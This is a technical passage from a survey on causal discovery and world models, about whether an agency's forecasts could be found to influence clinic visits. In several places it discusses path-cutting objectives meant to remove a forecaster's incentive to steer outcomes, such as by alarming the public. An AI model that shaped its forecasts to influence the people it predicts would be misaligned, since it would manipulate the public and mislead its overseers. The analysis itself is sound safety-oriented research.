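Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found a more extreme failure in DiBS, whose posteriors were usually much too narrow. On one family of graphs, when given few records, it sampled a graph with no arrows, in which no forecast influences anything, because its prior dominated the data. When the exact posterior is likely to be spread out, they recommend judging methods by a later task, such as estimating causal effects. A suitable task here would be to plant a weak influence path in a simulation, calculate its exact posterior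 probability and compare that with the probability the method assigns.

### Graphs over variables that nobody measured

All these methods require the graph's variables to be specified in advance. The health agency doesn't observe alarm directly, so it would have to infer both the level of alarm and the arrows into and out of it from counts of searches, phone calls and messages. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover such underlying variables from detailed observations.

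*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data*, a doctoral thesis by El Bouchattaoui (2025), notes that Bayesian causal discovery measures uncertainty about graphs over observed variables, including variables that change over time, but that little work does the same for latent variables, which have to be inferred. The thesis describes the 2022 work of Subramanian and colleagues as the only notable attempt, but limited to linear models with equal Gaussian noise.

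Subramanian and colleagues extended BCD Nets with a decoder that maps six latent variables to ten observed quantities. In their simplest test without labels, they gave the method the true order of the variables and the true strength of every arrow except one. It failed to learn the remaining arrow, both from 1,800 observations and from 900 observations combined with 900 experimental records. In later tests they labeled each experiment with the latent variables it had changed, and the method could then learn the arrows. An agency could supply such labels only if it knew which of its actions had changed alarm.

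## What data can reveal about an influence path

Even an exact graph posterior can fail to show whether an influence path exists. It can remain split between graphs with and without the path, no matter how many records the agency collects, or it can concentrate on a wrong graph. These two failures have different causes and remedies.

### Graphs that fit the same records

In an earlier example, three graphs linking forecasts, referrals and visits each had a probability of 1/3, and only one contained an influence path. With a score that treats the three alike, a million more records would leave the probability of the path at 1/3. The graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, in which two unconnected variables both point to a third.

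Extra assumptions can narrow the choice to one graph. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues note that a linear Gaussian model is identifiable (the records determine a single graph) if every variable has the same noise variance. If the variances differ, the records determine only the equivalence class. When the equal-noise assumption is false, a method that relies on it can be confident in the wrong graph. With two variables, the assumption implies that an effect always varies more than its cause, so the method labels the less variable quantity as the cause. Counting web searches in thousands instead of singly divides their variance by a million, and that change alone could make the method label searches as a cause of the forecast instead of an effect.

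Time stamps are safer, because if the agency publishes at nine on Monday morning, Monday afternoon's searches can't have caused the forecast. Experiments also help. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that experiments identify the whole graph if, for every arrow, some experiment sets exactly one of that arrow's two variables.

An agency that randomises its forecasts learns the direction of every causal arrow connected to the forecast, but not necessarily of arrows between later variables. Suppose the forecast affects both alarm and clinic visits. Alarm may bring parents to the clinic, or packed waiting rooms may alarm parents. Both graphs can fit the randomised records equally well, but in the second, removing alarm from the model does not change the predicted number of visits.

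### Hidden common causes

The order of events is not enough to show that the forecast influenced the visits if something unrecorded affects both. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, analyse this case using a possible cause, a later outcome and a hidden earlier variable that may affect either or both. Eight causal graphs are possible. If the possible cause and the outcome are correlated, five graphs remain, not all of which have an arrow from one to the other, so their procedure returns "no conclusion". If they are uncorrelated, three graphs remain, and none has that arrow.

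That last inference needs an assumption called faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only because arrows are missing, never because effects happen to cancel. Robins and colleagues give an example in which it fails. In clinic terms, let $H$ be informal reports from hospital doctors. Alarming reports raise the forecast, but they also lead pharmacies to treat sore throats, which keeps patients out of clinics. In standardised units,

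$$F = 0.9H + \varepsilon_F, \qquad Y = 0.72F - 0.8H + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(F,Y) = 0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.$$

The forecast strongly raises visits, but records of forecasts and visits show no correlation between them.

Any smooth prior gives exact cancellation a probability of zero, but near-cancellation has a positive probability. If the effect of the reports were −0.79 instead of −0.8, the correlation would be about 0.009. By the same BIC arithmetic as for a single arrow, it would take about 147,000 weekly records, or 2,800 years, to reach even odds that the correlation exists.

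Robins and colleagues prove a general theorem about this. A test is pointwise consistent if its chance of error approaches zero as the sample grows, whatever the truth is. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size keeps the chance of error low for every effect above a given strength. Under faithfulness, with a possible hidden common cause, pointwise consistent tests exist but uniformly consistent ones do not. For any number of records, some model has a large effect and a correlation too small to detect. The theorem applies to tests of any form, including Bayesian tests and scores such as BIC.

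The agency therefore can't claim that a path of strength 0.20 would have shown up after 1,000 weeks. A posterior with a fixed, smooth prior eventually converges on the truth, but the agency can't tell from the records how long that takes.

A third variable can sometimes show that a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the duty rota decides whether a cautious or a bold forecaster is working. If the rota is correlated with visits, but the correlation disappears once the forecast is known, then under faithfulness the forecast must affect visits, even if hidden common causes are possible. Here too, no sample size guarantees that the inference is reliable.

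Hidden mediators are less of a problem. In the framework of Robins and colleagues, an arrow between two recorded variables can stand for a directed path through any number of unrecorded ones, so an analyst can still infer from the records that influence exists, though not the route it takes.

### Effects that cancel

Near-cancellation is also common without hidden causes. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) measures how often it occurs in random graphs with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The paper calls a Gaussian model $\lambda$-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph allows to be non-zero is larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. For graphs of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, this condition failed in nearly all cases at $\lambda = 0.1$, in about 90% at 0.01 and in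 about 70% at 0.001.

One of their graph families has the shape of the clinic problem, with a single cause acting on a single outcome through $m$ separate mediators. They prove that the proportion of models that fail is at least

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{m(2^{m-1}+1)}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$, this is 14% with three mediators, 57% with five and more than 99.9% with eight. When the researchers kept every coefficient away from zero, failures became much rarer in tree-shaped graphs, which have only one route between any two variables. This made hardly any difference in the graphs with parallel mediators, because strong effects can cancel each other just as weak ones can.

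These figures overstate the danger for an agency that knows the order of its variables. A model fails the condition if any one of its many partial correlations is small, and algorithms that don't know the order may have to test many of them. Uhler and colleagues point out that in a fully recorded three-variable model with a known order, each arrow needs only one test, and cancellation between paths can't hide the arrow. The agency could still miss weak effects.

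A forecast's effects can still cancel out and go undetected when the mediators are unrecorded. For example, a forecast might lead to referrals that raise clinic visits, but also lead people to avoid crowded clinics, which lowers visits by the same amount. An agency that records neither referrals nor avoidance will find no effect when it compares forecasts with visits, even in a perfect experiment. Counting referrals would reveal both effects, provided that referrals also vary for reasons other than the forecast.

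### Paths that open only sometimes

A causal path may also have been inactive in every recorded week. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so someone who has only tried locked doors will conclude that pushing has no effect. Their meta-causal graph is a collection of causal graphs, each of which applies in one hidden "meta state" of the world, together with a rule that assigns every observed situation to a meta state.

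Family doctors might refer more patients only after a forecast above 150. If the agency has never published a forecast above 140, its records contain no evidence of this effect. A method that assumes one fixed graph can then rule out the arrow from forecasts to referrals with great confidence, and more weeks of ordinary forecasts only increase that mistaken confidence.

An influence path that is rarely active is nearly as hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues assume that a single graph learned from mixed data contains every arrow that was active in any part of the data. This may hold with unlimited records, but if referrals respond to the forecast with a strength of 0.20 in only one week out of 20, a linear model fitted to all the weeks gives an average strength of about 0.01. In the single-arrow calculation, that lowers the partial correlation from 0.1 to 0.005 and raises the number of records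 needed for even odds from 645 to more than 500,000.

Their agent looks for missing arrows by experiment. It earns a reward for visiting states where the arrows' probabilities are most uncertain, and it sets variables directly to check whether others respond. In a simulated chemistry task, removing these direct checks lowered prediction accuracy in unfamiliar states from 63% to 48% in one test, although results varied widely between runs. The checks made little difference in a version of the task with a different structure.

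This kind of curiosity has two drawbacks for a forecaster. The reward depends on the model's uncertainty, so it gives little incentive to explore states where the model is wrongly confident that a causal arrow is absent. Exploring would also mean publishing frightening forecasts to see how the public reacts.

### Forecasts that never varied

Predictors pose a particular difficulty because a forecast is the output of a program, whereas the suspected cause in many scientific datasets varies partly by chance. If the agency kept the program's inputs, the past forecasts add no information to them.

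The agency that always published $F = 2X$, twice the number of visits that the forecast doesn't cause, can learn only the sum $c = a + 2b = 2$ from its records. Here $a$ is the effect of $X$ on visits and $b$ is the effect of the forecast by all routes. A graph without the arrow from forecast to visits ($a = 2$, $b = 0$) therefore fits the records as well as the true graph ($a = 1$, $b = 0.5$).

As records accumulate, the ratio $B$ of the two marginal likelihoods approaches the ratio of the prior densities at $c = 2$:

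$$B \to \frac{p(c=2 \mid \text{arrow})}{p(c=2 \mid \text{no arrow})}.$$

Suppose the priors for $a$ and $b$ are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, respectively. Then $c$ has a variance of 4 without the arrow and $4 + 4 \times 0.25 = 5$ with it. The two densities are 0.121 and 0.120, so $B$ is 0.99. A prior probability of 0.50 for the arrow becomes 0.497, and one of 0.10 becomes 0.099. No amount of further data from the same forecasting rule changes these posterior probabilities.

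BIC gives a different answer, $B = 1/\sqrt{n}$, because the best fit is the same for both graphs and only the penalty of $\tfrac12 \ln n$ for the extra parameter remains.

| Records | Probability of the arrow, exact posterior | Probability of the arrow, BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

BIC's penalty makes sense when more data keep narrowing the estimate of every parameter. Here, more data never narrow the range of $b$ for a given $c$, so BIC counts increasingly against a real arrow even though the data provide no evidence either way. Other preferences for simple graphs have a similar effect. For instance, the training objective of Zhao and colleagues penalises the probability of every arrow, which favours leaving an arrow out when the data provide no evidence about it.

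Tests of conditional independence fail too. Once $X$ is known, the forecast is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. An algorithm that deletes an arrow whenever it finds such an independence will delete the arrow from forecast to visits.

An exact posterior avoids this mistake, but it is essentially the same as the designers' prior. If they assigned influence a probability of 0.01, the posterior probability stays near 0.01 even after a century of records.

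Outside knowledge can help determine whether the forecast has influence when the data alone cannot. If other studies show that $a$ is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $c = 2$ would be very surprising without influence from the forecast, and $B$ rises to more than 30,000. Rounding can also help. Suppose the agency rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10, so the published figure jumps from 140 to 150 when $X$ moves from 72.4 to 72.6. If visits otherwise change smoothly with $X$, a jump of about five visits at that point would be evidence of influence.

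### Randomised and withheld forecasts

The surest remedy is to make forecasts vary by chance. The agency could toss a coin to decide whether to add 10 to its forecast or subtract 10. The toss is unrelated to illness, hospital reports or anything else that affects visits, so any relation between the toss and later visits must come from the forecast. Robins and colleagues note that randomisation restores uniformly consistent tests, which means the agency can work out in advance how many weeks of data it needs.

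If visits vary by 15 for other reasons, the standard error of the estimated effect is $15/(10\sqrt{n})$. After 100 weeks it is 0.15, which is small enough to detect the total effect of 0.50. Estimating a total effect of 0.20 with the same relative precision would take 625 weeks. An agency that published separate forecasts for 50 regions could collect 625 weekly observations in about three months, provided that people didn't react to the forecasts for neighbouring regions.

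A health agency may be unwilling to publish deliberately altered figures. It could instead withhold the forecast in randomly chosen weeks, which measures the effect of publishing a forecast at all. Either design tests only the range of forecasts it includes, so a shift of 10 gives no information about what happens at 200. Alarm that lasts longer than a week would also make it harder to compare one week with the next.

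Randomising the forecast does not alone reveal how its total effect divides among the mediators. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) stresses that unbiased estimates of path-specific effects depend on structural assumptions. One is that nothing unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome, which randomising the forecast does not guarantee.

In the clinic example, alarm has a coefficient of 0.6 and the path through referrals has a strength of 0.20. Suppose nobody records referrals or local news of a child's death. The news accounts for half of the variation in alarm that forecasts don't cause, and each unit of it also brings in 0.8 visits directly. A regression of visits on randomised forecasts and alarm then gives alarm a coefficient of 1.0 and the forecast a direct effect of zero. The total is correct, since $0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.50$, but the path through referrals appears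 to be absent. If the unrecorded factor kept people away instead, with an effect of −0.8, the same regression would give alarm a coefficient of 0.2 and the forecast a direct effect of 0.40, twice its true size. More weeks of randomised forecasts would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

An experiment that set the level of public alarm would settle the split, but nobody can run one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that needs no interventions on the mediator and makes questions about mediation testable in future randomised trials. The agency might split its forecast into parts that act by different routes, for example by randomising the bulletin to the public independently of the bulletin to family doctors. If the public bulletin acts only through alarm and the doctors' bulletin only through referrals, comparing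 outcomes with and without each bulletin gives the effect of each route. This would fail if parents heard about the doctors' bulletin from their doctor, because that bulletin could then also act through alarm.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong graph

Good predictions are poor evidence that a model has the right graph. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausaLab* with language models acting as experimenters. Each task has a hidden, randomly generated structural causal model with three to seven variables that describe crystals in an imaginary laboratory. The agent studies earlier measurements, adjusts properties of one crystal and observes the results. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal governed by the same equations and write down the causal graph.

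The researchers scored graphs by edge $F_1$, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. On six-variable tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, had these results:

| Information available | Correct predictions | Edge $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

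An evaluator who looked only at predictions would have chosen the version with the much worse graph. For a path-cutting objective, that graph could be missing a path.

The experiments seem to work best when the agent chooses them. When the researchers gave the smaller GPT-5-mini results from a well-designed series of experiments instead of letting it experiment, its accuracy on four-variable tasks rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. Hidden disturbances to variables other than the frequency also made the graphs worse, lowering edge $F_1$ from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70, while accuracy stayed near 48%.

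Many runs failed because the agent stopped too soon. It left about half of the permitted experiments unused in both successful and failed runs, and in the failed runs it often ended with a model that contradicted its own data. Asking the agent to check its model against those data before answering raised accuracy on four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%.

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may recover graphs much better. Part of the gap may also come from the data, because observations alone can leave the direction of arrows undetermined, however good the reasoner is. The tasks are easier than the agency's in one important way, since the agent knows the names of all the variables except the occasional disturbance.

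### When the graph is known

Suppose the agency overcomes all this and knows the true graph. It may still be unable to compute the cut from experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the exact condition. Call an arrow permitted if the objective lets influence through it, and blocked otherwise. A variable $R$, other than the forecast itself, is a recanting witness if three paths exist:

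- a path from the forecast to $R$ that uses only permitted arrows
- a path from $R$ to the outcome that uses only permitted arrows
- a path from $R$ to the outcome that includes a blocked arrow

If the graph contains a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from every possible experiment on the recorded variables. If it contains none, and there are no hidden common causes, experiments identify the effect. Farquhar and colleagues appear to reverse the condition when they restate the theorem, writing that the effect is unidentifiable "if and only if there is no node" of this kind. But they apply the original version, pointing to such a node in their own graph and concluding that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects their objective uses.

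The name refers to a witness who changes their story. In an example from Avin and colleagues, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. One might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have had without it. Pneumonia is the witness here, because the answer depends on its level with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its level without AZT for its effect on antibiotics. AZT also causes headaches, which affect survival only through painkillers. The same question about painkillers therefore has no such witness, and experiments can answer it.

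Staffing can play this role in the clinic case. Shorter queues calm the public, so part of staffing's permitted effect runs through public alarm, the path the designers want to cut. To cut it, they need the queues that follow the candidate forecast for one purpose and the queues that follow the default forecast for another, but they can't observe both in the same week.

Two models from the proof by Avin and colleagues, with clinic labels added, show why this matters. Weeks come in three equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The table gives the queues under the default forecast and under a high one.

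| Type of week | World A: default, high | World B: default, high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | short, long | short, short |
| 2 | long, short | long, short |
| 3 | long, short | long, long |

In both worlds, queues are short in a third of weeks under the default forecast and in two thirds under the high one, so experiments can't tell the worlds apart. Suppose the public is calm exactly when queues are short. Clinics always cope if queues are short or the public is calm, and half the time otherwise. The cut combines the queues from the high forecast with the public mood from the default. In World A, at least one of the two is favourable every week, so clinics always cope. In World B, both are unfavourable in weeks of type 3, so clinics cope five sixths of the time.

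Two world models with the correct graph could therefore match the results of every experiment and still give the same forecast different scores. The scores differ because the models make different assumptions about noise, which determine how the same week would have gone in each model under another forecast. If all the models in an ensemble shared those assumptions, they would give the same score even though no experiment supports it.

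Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. In a linear model, the average outcome depends only on the averages of its causes, which experiments can measure separately. The earlier arithmetic for retained influence holds for this reason, but would fail if the public's reactions had thresholds.

The theorem is a bigger problem for the score than for removing the control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues argue that all their ways of supplying the default values remove this incentive, even when the values are inaccurate, because no directed path leads from the action to the supplied value. If so, a wrong assumption about noise, like the earlier parametric errors, shifts the best forecast without restoring a reward for alarming people.

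Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing different arrows to block. Avin and colleagues prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. The agency could block the arrow from forecast to alarm and allow staffing to affect alarm, but the objective would then reward forecasts that lead to extra staff, which calms the public and makes visits more predictable. If the agency also blocked the arrow from forecast to staffing, it would lose the useful influence it meant to keep.

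## World models that plan with many causal graphs

When the data leave several causal graphs plausible, a planner can use many of them instead of choosing one. Researchers have built systems that do this for computer networks, robots and simulated laboratories. The systems differ in where their graphs come from and how long they keep one graph before sampling another.

### Drawing graphs inside the planning search

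*Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2012; first presented in 2008) treats the causal graph as a hidden part of the environment. The agent maintains a network of computers. At every step, a running computer fails with probability 1/30, and each failed neighbour adds a 1/10 chance of bringing it down. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each running computer and loses 1 for each reboot. It is told what a reboot does, but not which computers are connected.

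The agent keeps eight or ten candidate graphs. For each graph, it stores a weight and counts of how often each outcome has followed each combination of parent values. After a real transition, the agent multiplies each graph's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that graph. If predictions from the whole set have been poor for long enough, the agent draws a new set by MCMC. To choose an action, it simulates two steps ahead. At each simulated step, it draws a graph according to the weights, uses that graph to draw the next state, and updates the weights as if the step had really happened.

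If the agent updates the weights of its graphs during each simulated run, the runs have the same distribution as runs in which it draws one graph at the start and keeps it. Suppose a graph with referrals has a weight of 0.1. Simulated visits that only referrals explain well would raise that weight, so later steps of the same run would use the graph more often.

In a chain of 10 computers, the agent reached the optimal return within 200 steps, as fast as an agent that knew the true graph. In a tree of 13, it took a few hundred steps, while an agent that let every computer depend on every other had not improved after 1,500. In a dense network of 12 computers, the agent learned the dynamics faster than the agent with the true graph, even though its own graphs were still far from correct. A computer in a fully connected group of six has at least $2^6 = 64$ combinations of parent values, each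 with its own failure probability to estimate. A graph with fewer arrows has far fewer probabilities to estimate, so leaving out real arrows improved predictions at first. An agency with few records could also predict better by leaving out real arrows, even if one of them belonged to an influence path.

### One graph per episode

*Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2023) introduces C-PSRL, a method in which experts supply part of the causal graph by listing arrows they know exist, such as one from a medicine to blood pressure. At the start of each episode, C-PSRL draws a full graph that contains all the listed arrows, then draws transition probabilities for that graph. It computes the best policy for the resulting model, follows it for the whole episode, and then updates its distributions over graphs and transition probabilities.

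They bound the Bayesian regret, which is the return lost by comparison with the optimal policy, averaged over the prior. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, it grows no faster than

$$\tilde{O}\Big(\big(H^{5/2}N^{1+Z/2}d_Y + \sqrt{H\,2^{\,d_X-\eta}}\,\big)\sqrt{K}\Big),$$

where $d_X$ is the number of present state and action variables, $d_Y$ the number of next-state variables, $N$ the number of values each can take, and $Z$ the largest number of parents any variable has. The experts supply at least $\eta$ parents for every next-state variable. The term with $d_Y$ is the cost of learning the probabilities, and the term with $\eta$ is the cost of learning the graph. One more known parent per variable divides the cost of learning the graph by $\sqrt{2}$.

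The bound assumes that every arrow on the experts' list is real, that the designers know $Z$, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the true model comes from the prior. The experts may omit real arrows, because the method can add them. But if the designers limit visits to two parents, and the experts list alarm and staffing as parents, then every graph with an arrow from referrals to visits has zero prior probability. Mutti and colleagues leave misspecified priors to future work.

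They also prove that, after enough episodes, a graph picked at random from those the method used will probably contain every true arrow. The proof assumes that leaving out any true arrow lowers the best achievable return by more than some amount $\varepsilon$, and the number of episodes needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A path-cutting objective can violate that assumption. In the clinic example, leaving referrals out of the model doesn't lower the best score under the cut, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method would find them.

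In the experiments, C-PSRL was given two parents of every variable. On randomly generated problems with nine input variables, it lost much less return over 500 episodes than posterior sampling without a graph, and nearly as little as a version given the whole graph. In a taxi game on a five-by-five grid, it found a good policy, while the version without a graph was still losing return at a steady rate after 400 episodes.

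### One policy for every graph

A graph can also be an input to the policy. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, study networks that learn to act by copying an expert. If a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, it may brake only when the brake light is already on, because the light and the braking always occur together. The paper reproduces earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, in which a model given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than a model without them. When driving in a simulated city, the model given past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

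Their remedy represents a graph over $n$ inputs as a string $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, which shows which inputs cause the expert's action. One network learns a policy for all $2^n$ graphs:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big).$$

The network receives $G$ and the inputs that $G$ keeps, with the rest set to zero. Training draws the graphs uniformly at random. After training, the method searches for the right graph, either by asking an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most or by running the policies and comparing their returns. The finished system uses only that graph. This worked significantly better than dropout, which in effect acts on the mixture of all the graphs. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a simulated two-armed robot and also fixes a single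 graph before testing.

A forecasting agency should not choose its causal graph by comparing returns, because this selects on real outcomes and would favour whichever graph recommended the most influential forecasts. Asking an expert instead does not favour such graphs, as long as the expert answers without seeing how the forecasts turned out.

### Random masks from a dense model

In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) keep using many causal graphs after training. Their model, CADY, predicts a robot's next state from its present state and action. In each graph, arrows run only from present variables to next-state variables.

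They begin by training a dense network, in which every input can affect every output. They then apply integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For input $i$ and output $j$ of the network $\mathcal{M}$, the attribution is

$$a_{ij} = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}_j(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

All the inputs move together from zero to their actual values, and the integral adds up the output's sensitivity to input $i$ along the way. The method turns each attribution into the probability of an arrow by dividing it by the largest one, taking the cube root, and keeping the result between 0.02 and 0.98:

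$$p_{ij} = \min\Big(0.98,\; \max\Big(0.02,\; \sqrt[3]{|a_{ij}|/a_{\max}}\Big)\Big).$$

The cube root raises weak scores, so an input with an eighth of the largest attribution gets a probability of 0.5, and one with a thousandth gets 0.1.

A second network then learns to predict with random masks. An encoder turns the inputs into the same number of internal features. Each next-state variable has its own decoder, which receives only the features that the mask lets through and outputs a mean and a variance. The network draws a new mask for every prediction, both in training and when the planner simulates the effects of an action.

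The main comparison was with PETS, the ensemble method described earlier. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing an object with a robot arm, CADY performed similarly with much less computation, about a twentieth as much for the arm. When one sensor reading was frozen partway through each trial, CADY's performance fell by 1.6 percentage points less than that of PETS in the pole task and 6.1 points less in the arm task. With random noise in the readings, the advantages were 1.2 and 13 points.

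They also drove a simulated four-wheeled robot called Jackal across rough ground. One of the two missions included a steep climb. The table gives the share of successful runs at some of the noise levels they tested:

| Variance of the noise | First mission: CADY | First mission: PETS | Steep mission: CADY | Steep mission: PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
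| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Murillo-González and colleagues write that CADY did better at all noise levels in both missions, but PETS was ahead on the steep mission at variances of 0.2 and 0.5. PETS also succeeded more often on the first mission with moderate noise than with none, so resistance to noise cannot explain the whole gap. In another test, halfway through a run, the researchers changed how strongly the robot responded to its controls, and CADY's predictions worsened less than those of the other models. This alters the strength of existing arrows without adding a new one. The researchers also ran the simulation-trained model on a real Jackal, but they give no success rates or errors.

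Only one comparison isolates the benefit of using many graphs. Replacing CADY's random masks with a single fixed graph lowered performance by 3.2% in the pole task and 5.8% in the arm task. De Haan and colleagues found instead that choosing one graph worked better than mixing several, but their method could test the graphs by experiment before choosing. CADY doesn't test its graphs this way, so a fixed graph keeps any errors in the attributions.

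### Limits of the masks

In the earlier example, alarm or referrals drove visits, but probably not both. CADY samples each arrow independently, so its masks would leave out both paths far more often than they should.

Drawing a new mask for every prediction causes a further problem in long simulations. Suppose an arrow has a probability of 0.1 and the agency simulates 12 weeks. If it draws one graph per run, the arrow is present throughout in a tenth of the runs. If it draws a new graph each week, the arrow is present throughout in only one run in a trillion. In most runs the arrow then appears in only some weeks, which weakens its effect. A planner looking for the worst case would almost never simulate a run in which the influence path is always open. Ross and Pineau also draw a graph at each simulated step, but their weight updates preserve the connection between steps. C-PSRL avoids the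 problem by keeping its graph for the whole episode.

The lower limit of 0.02 is a useful but weak precaution. It prevents the method from ruling out any arrow that the architecture allows, but a planner that draws 20 masks has a 67% chance of drawing none that include a given arrow at that limit. A path made of two such arrows appears in one draw out of 2,500 on average. The limit also lets in false arrows. The arm task has 27 inputs and 20 outputs, or 540 possible arrows, so a mask would contain about 11 on average even if none of them were real.

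More seriously, including an arrow in a mask doesn't determine how strong its effect is. The second network learns from the same records as the dense one. If past forecasts hardly varied on their own, both networks can learn almost no response to the forecast, and opening the connection in 2% of predictions changes the predicted visits very little. By contrast, many draws from an exact Bayesian posterior would include a substantial effect, as in the penalised regression discussed earlier.

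In the same regression, the dense model's errors carry over to the scores. Suppose the inputs vary by similar amounts and alarm has the largest attribution, with a coefficient of 0.6. If the dense model has correctly learned the forecast's extra effect, 0.20, the arrow gets a probability of $\sqrt[3]{0.20/0.6} = 0.69$. If regularisation has shrunk the effect to 0.01, it gets 0.26. If the model has learned no sensitivity to the forecast, the arrow gets the minimum of 0.02.

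These numbers measure relative strength, not the probability that an arrow exists. A strong effect estimated from ten records therefore scores higher than a weak effect estimated from a million. In the pole task, CADY gave one true arrow, from the pole's angular speed to the cart's speed, a lower probability than the researchers expected. They suspect the evidence for it was weaker. They also acknowledge that integrated gradients was not designed to test for causes, so they call their model "causally-informed".

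The masks can also fail to cut a path completely, because they remove internal features rather than inputs. The encoder is a linear layer, and the published design does not tie each feature to a single input. If the layer mixes the forecast into the feature for alarm, masking the forecast's own feature leaves some of the forecast's influence in place.

### Causal models revised by experiment

A method that can add variables and arrows to its models depends less on the graphs it starts with. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model maintains a population of competing structural causal models. In the physics tests, it starts with three to six models, each a file that lists variables, arrows, equations and parameter values.

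In each round the language model proposes two to four experiments and records what every causal model predicts for them. EvoSCM runs the experiment on which the predictions disagree most, giving more weight to the better-supported models. The language model then describes each causal model's errors in a short rule, such as "the force fades faster at long range", and revises that causal model to fit. It may change a parameter or an equation, add or remove an arrow, or introduce a hidden variable. Finally, it checks the revised causal model against all earlier experiments and discards it if it contradicts them.

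The main test used *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In each world, an agent places particles, watches how they move, and submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation. The agent passes if the program's normalised squared error is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 90%.

| Language model | Method | Explanation score | Normalised error | Passed in one attempt | Passed within five |
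|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard agent | 39.8% | 0.525 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | EvoSCM | 65.3% | 0.0023 | 38.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard agent | 51.6% | 0.028 | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | EvoSCM | 75.1% | 0.00028 | 56.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard agent | 63.6% | 0.00078 | 34.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | EvoSCM | 79.1% | 0.00010 | 43.8% | 72.7% |

The improvement is large, though smaller for the strongest model, and newer models may need the method less. The figures are hard to compare with those from the original benchmark. Wiemann and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% of the 22 worlds in one attempt without EvoSCM, three times the rate in the table. All five-attempt rates in the table are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the EvoSCM tests used only the 11 public worlds.

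With GPT-5.5, keeping four causal models instead of one raised the explanation score from 63.3% to 74.9%, and keeping more than six brought no further gain. Choosing experiments at random had a larger effect, lowering the score to 47.5%. Writing the hypotheses as ordinary text instead of causal models lowered it to 48.2%.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, EvoSCM also recovered the exact graph of small gene networks in 77% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the standard agent. However, the task allowed at most six arrows and required every candidate graph to contain a directed path from the external signal to the measured gene. In the clinic case, requiring such a path would mean telling the system in advance that the forecast influences visits. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether EvoSCM would discover an influence path that nobody had suspected.

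The physics worlds come closer to that problem, because some contain unseen particles or forces. Wiemann and colleagues found that even the strongest agents consistently failed on worlds with hidden structure. EvoSCM can add hidden variables, but the average scores don't show how much this helped in those worlds.

A forecasting agency would also face a difficulty because the instructions for revision favour changing parameters and equations over changing the graph. Suppose every model in the population lacks referrals and includes staffing with no effect on visits. When predictions fail, giving staffing a coefficient of 2 visits per shift would fit past records without a new arrow, producing the misrouted path described earlier. An experiment that changed staffing independently of the forecast would expose the error. But EvoSCM chooses experiments on which its models disagree, so it might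 not pick this one unless some model already attributed the effect to something else.

### Return, accuracy and retained influence

These studies measured return, prediction error, robustness to corrupted inputs and sometimes how closely the learned graphs matched the true ones. None cut an influence path and then measured the retained influence in the true system. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), whose world model learns a single implicit graph, did not do this either. It reports return when actions take effect after random delays, and how well the model transfers to new tasks.

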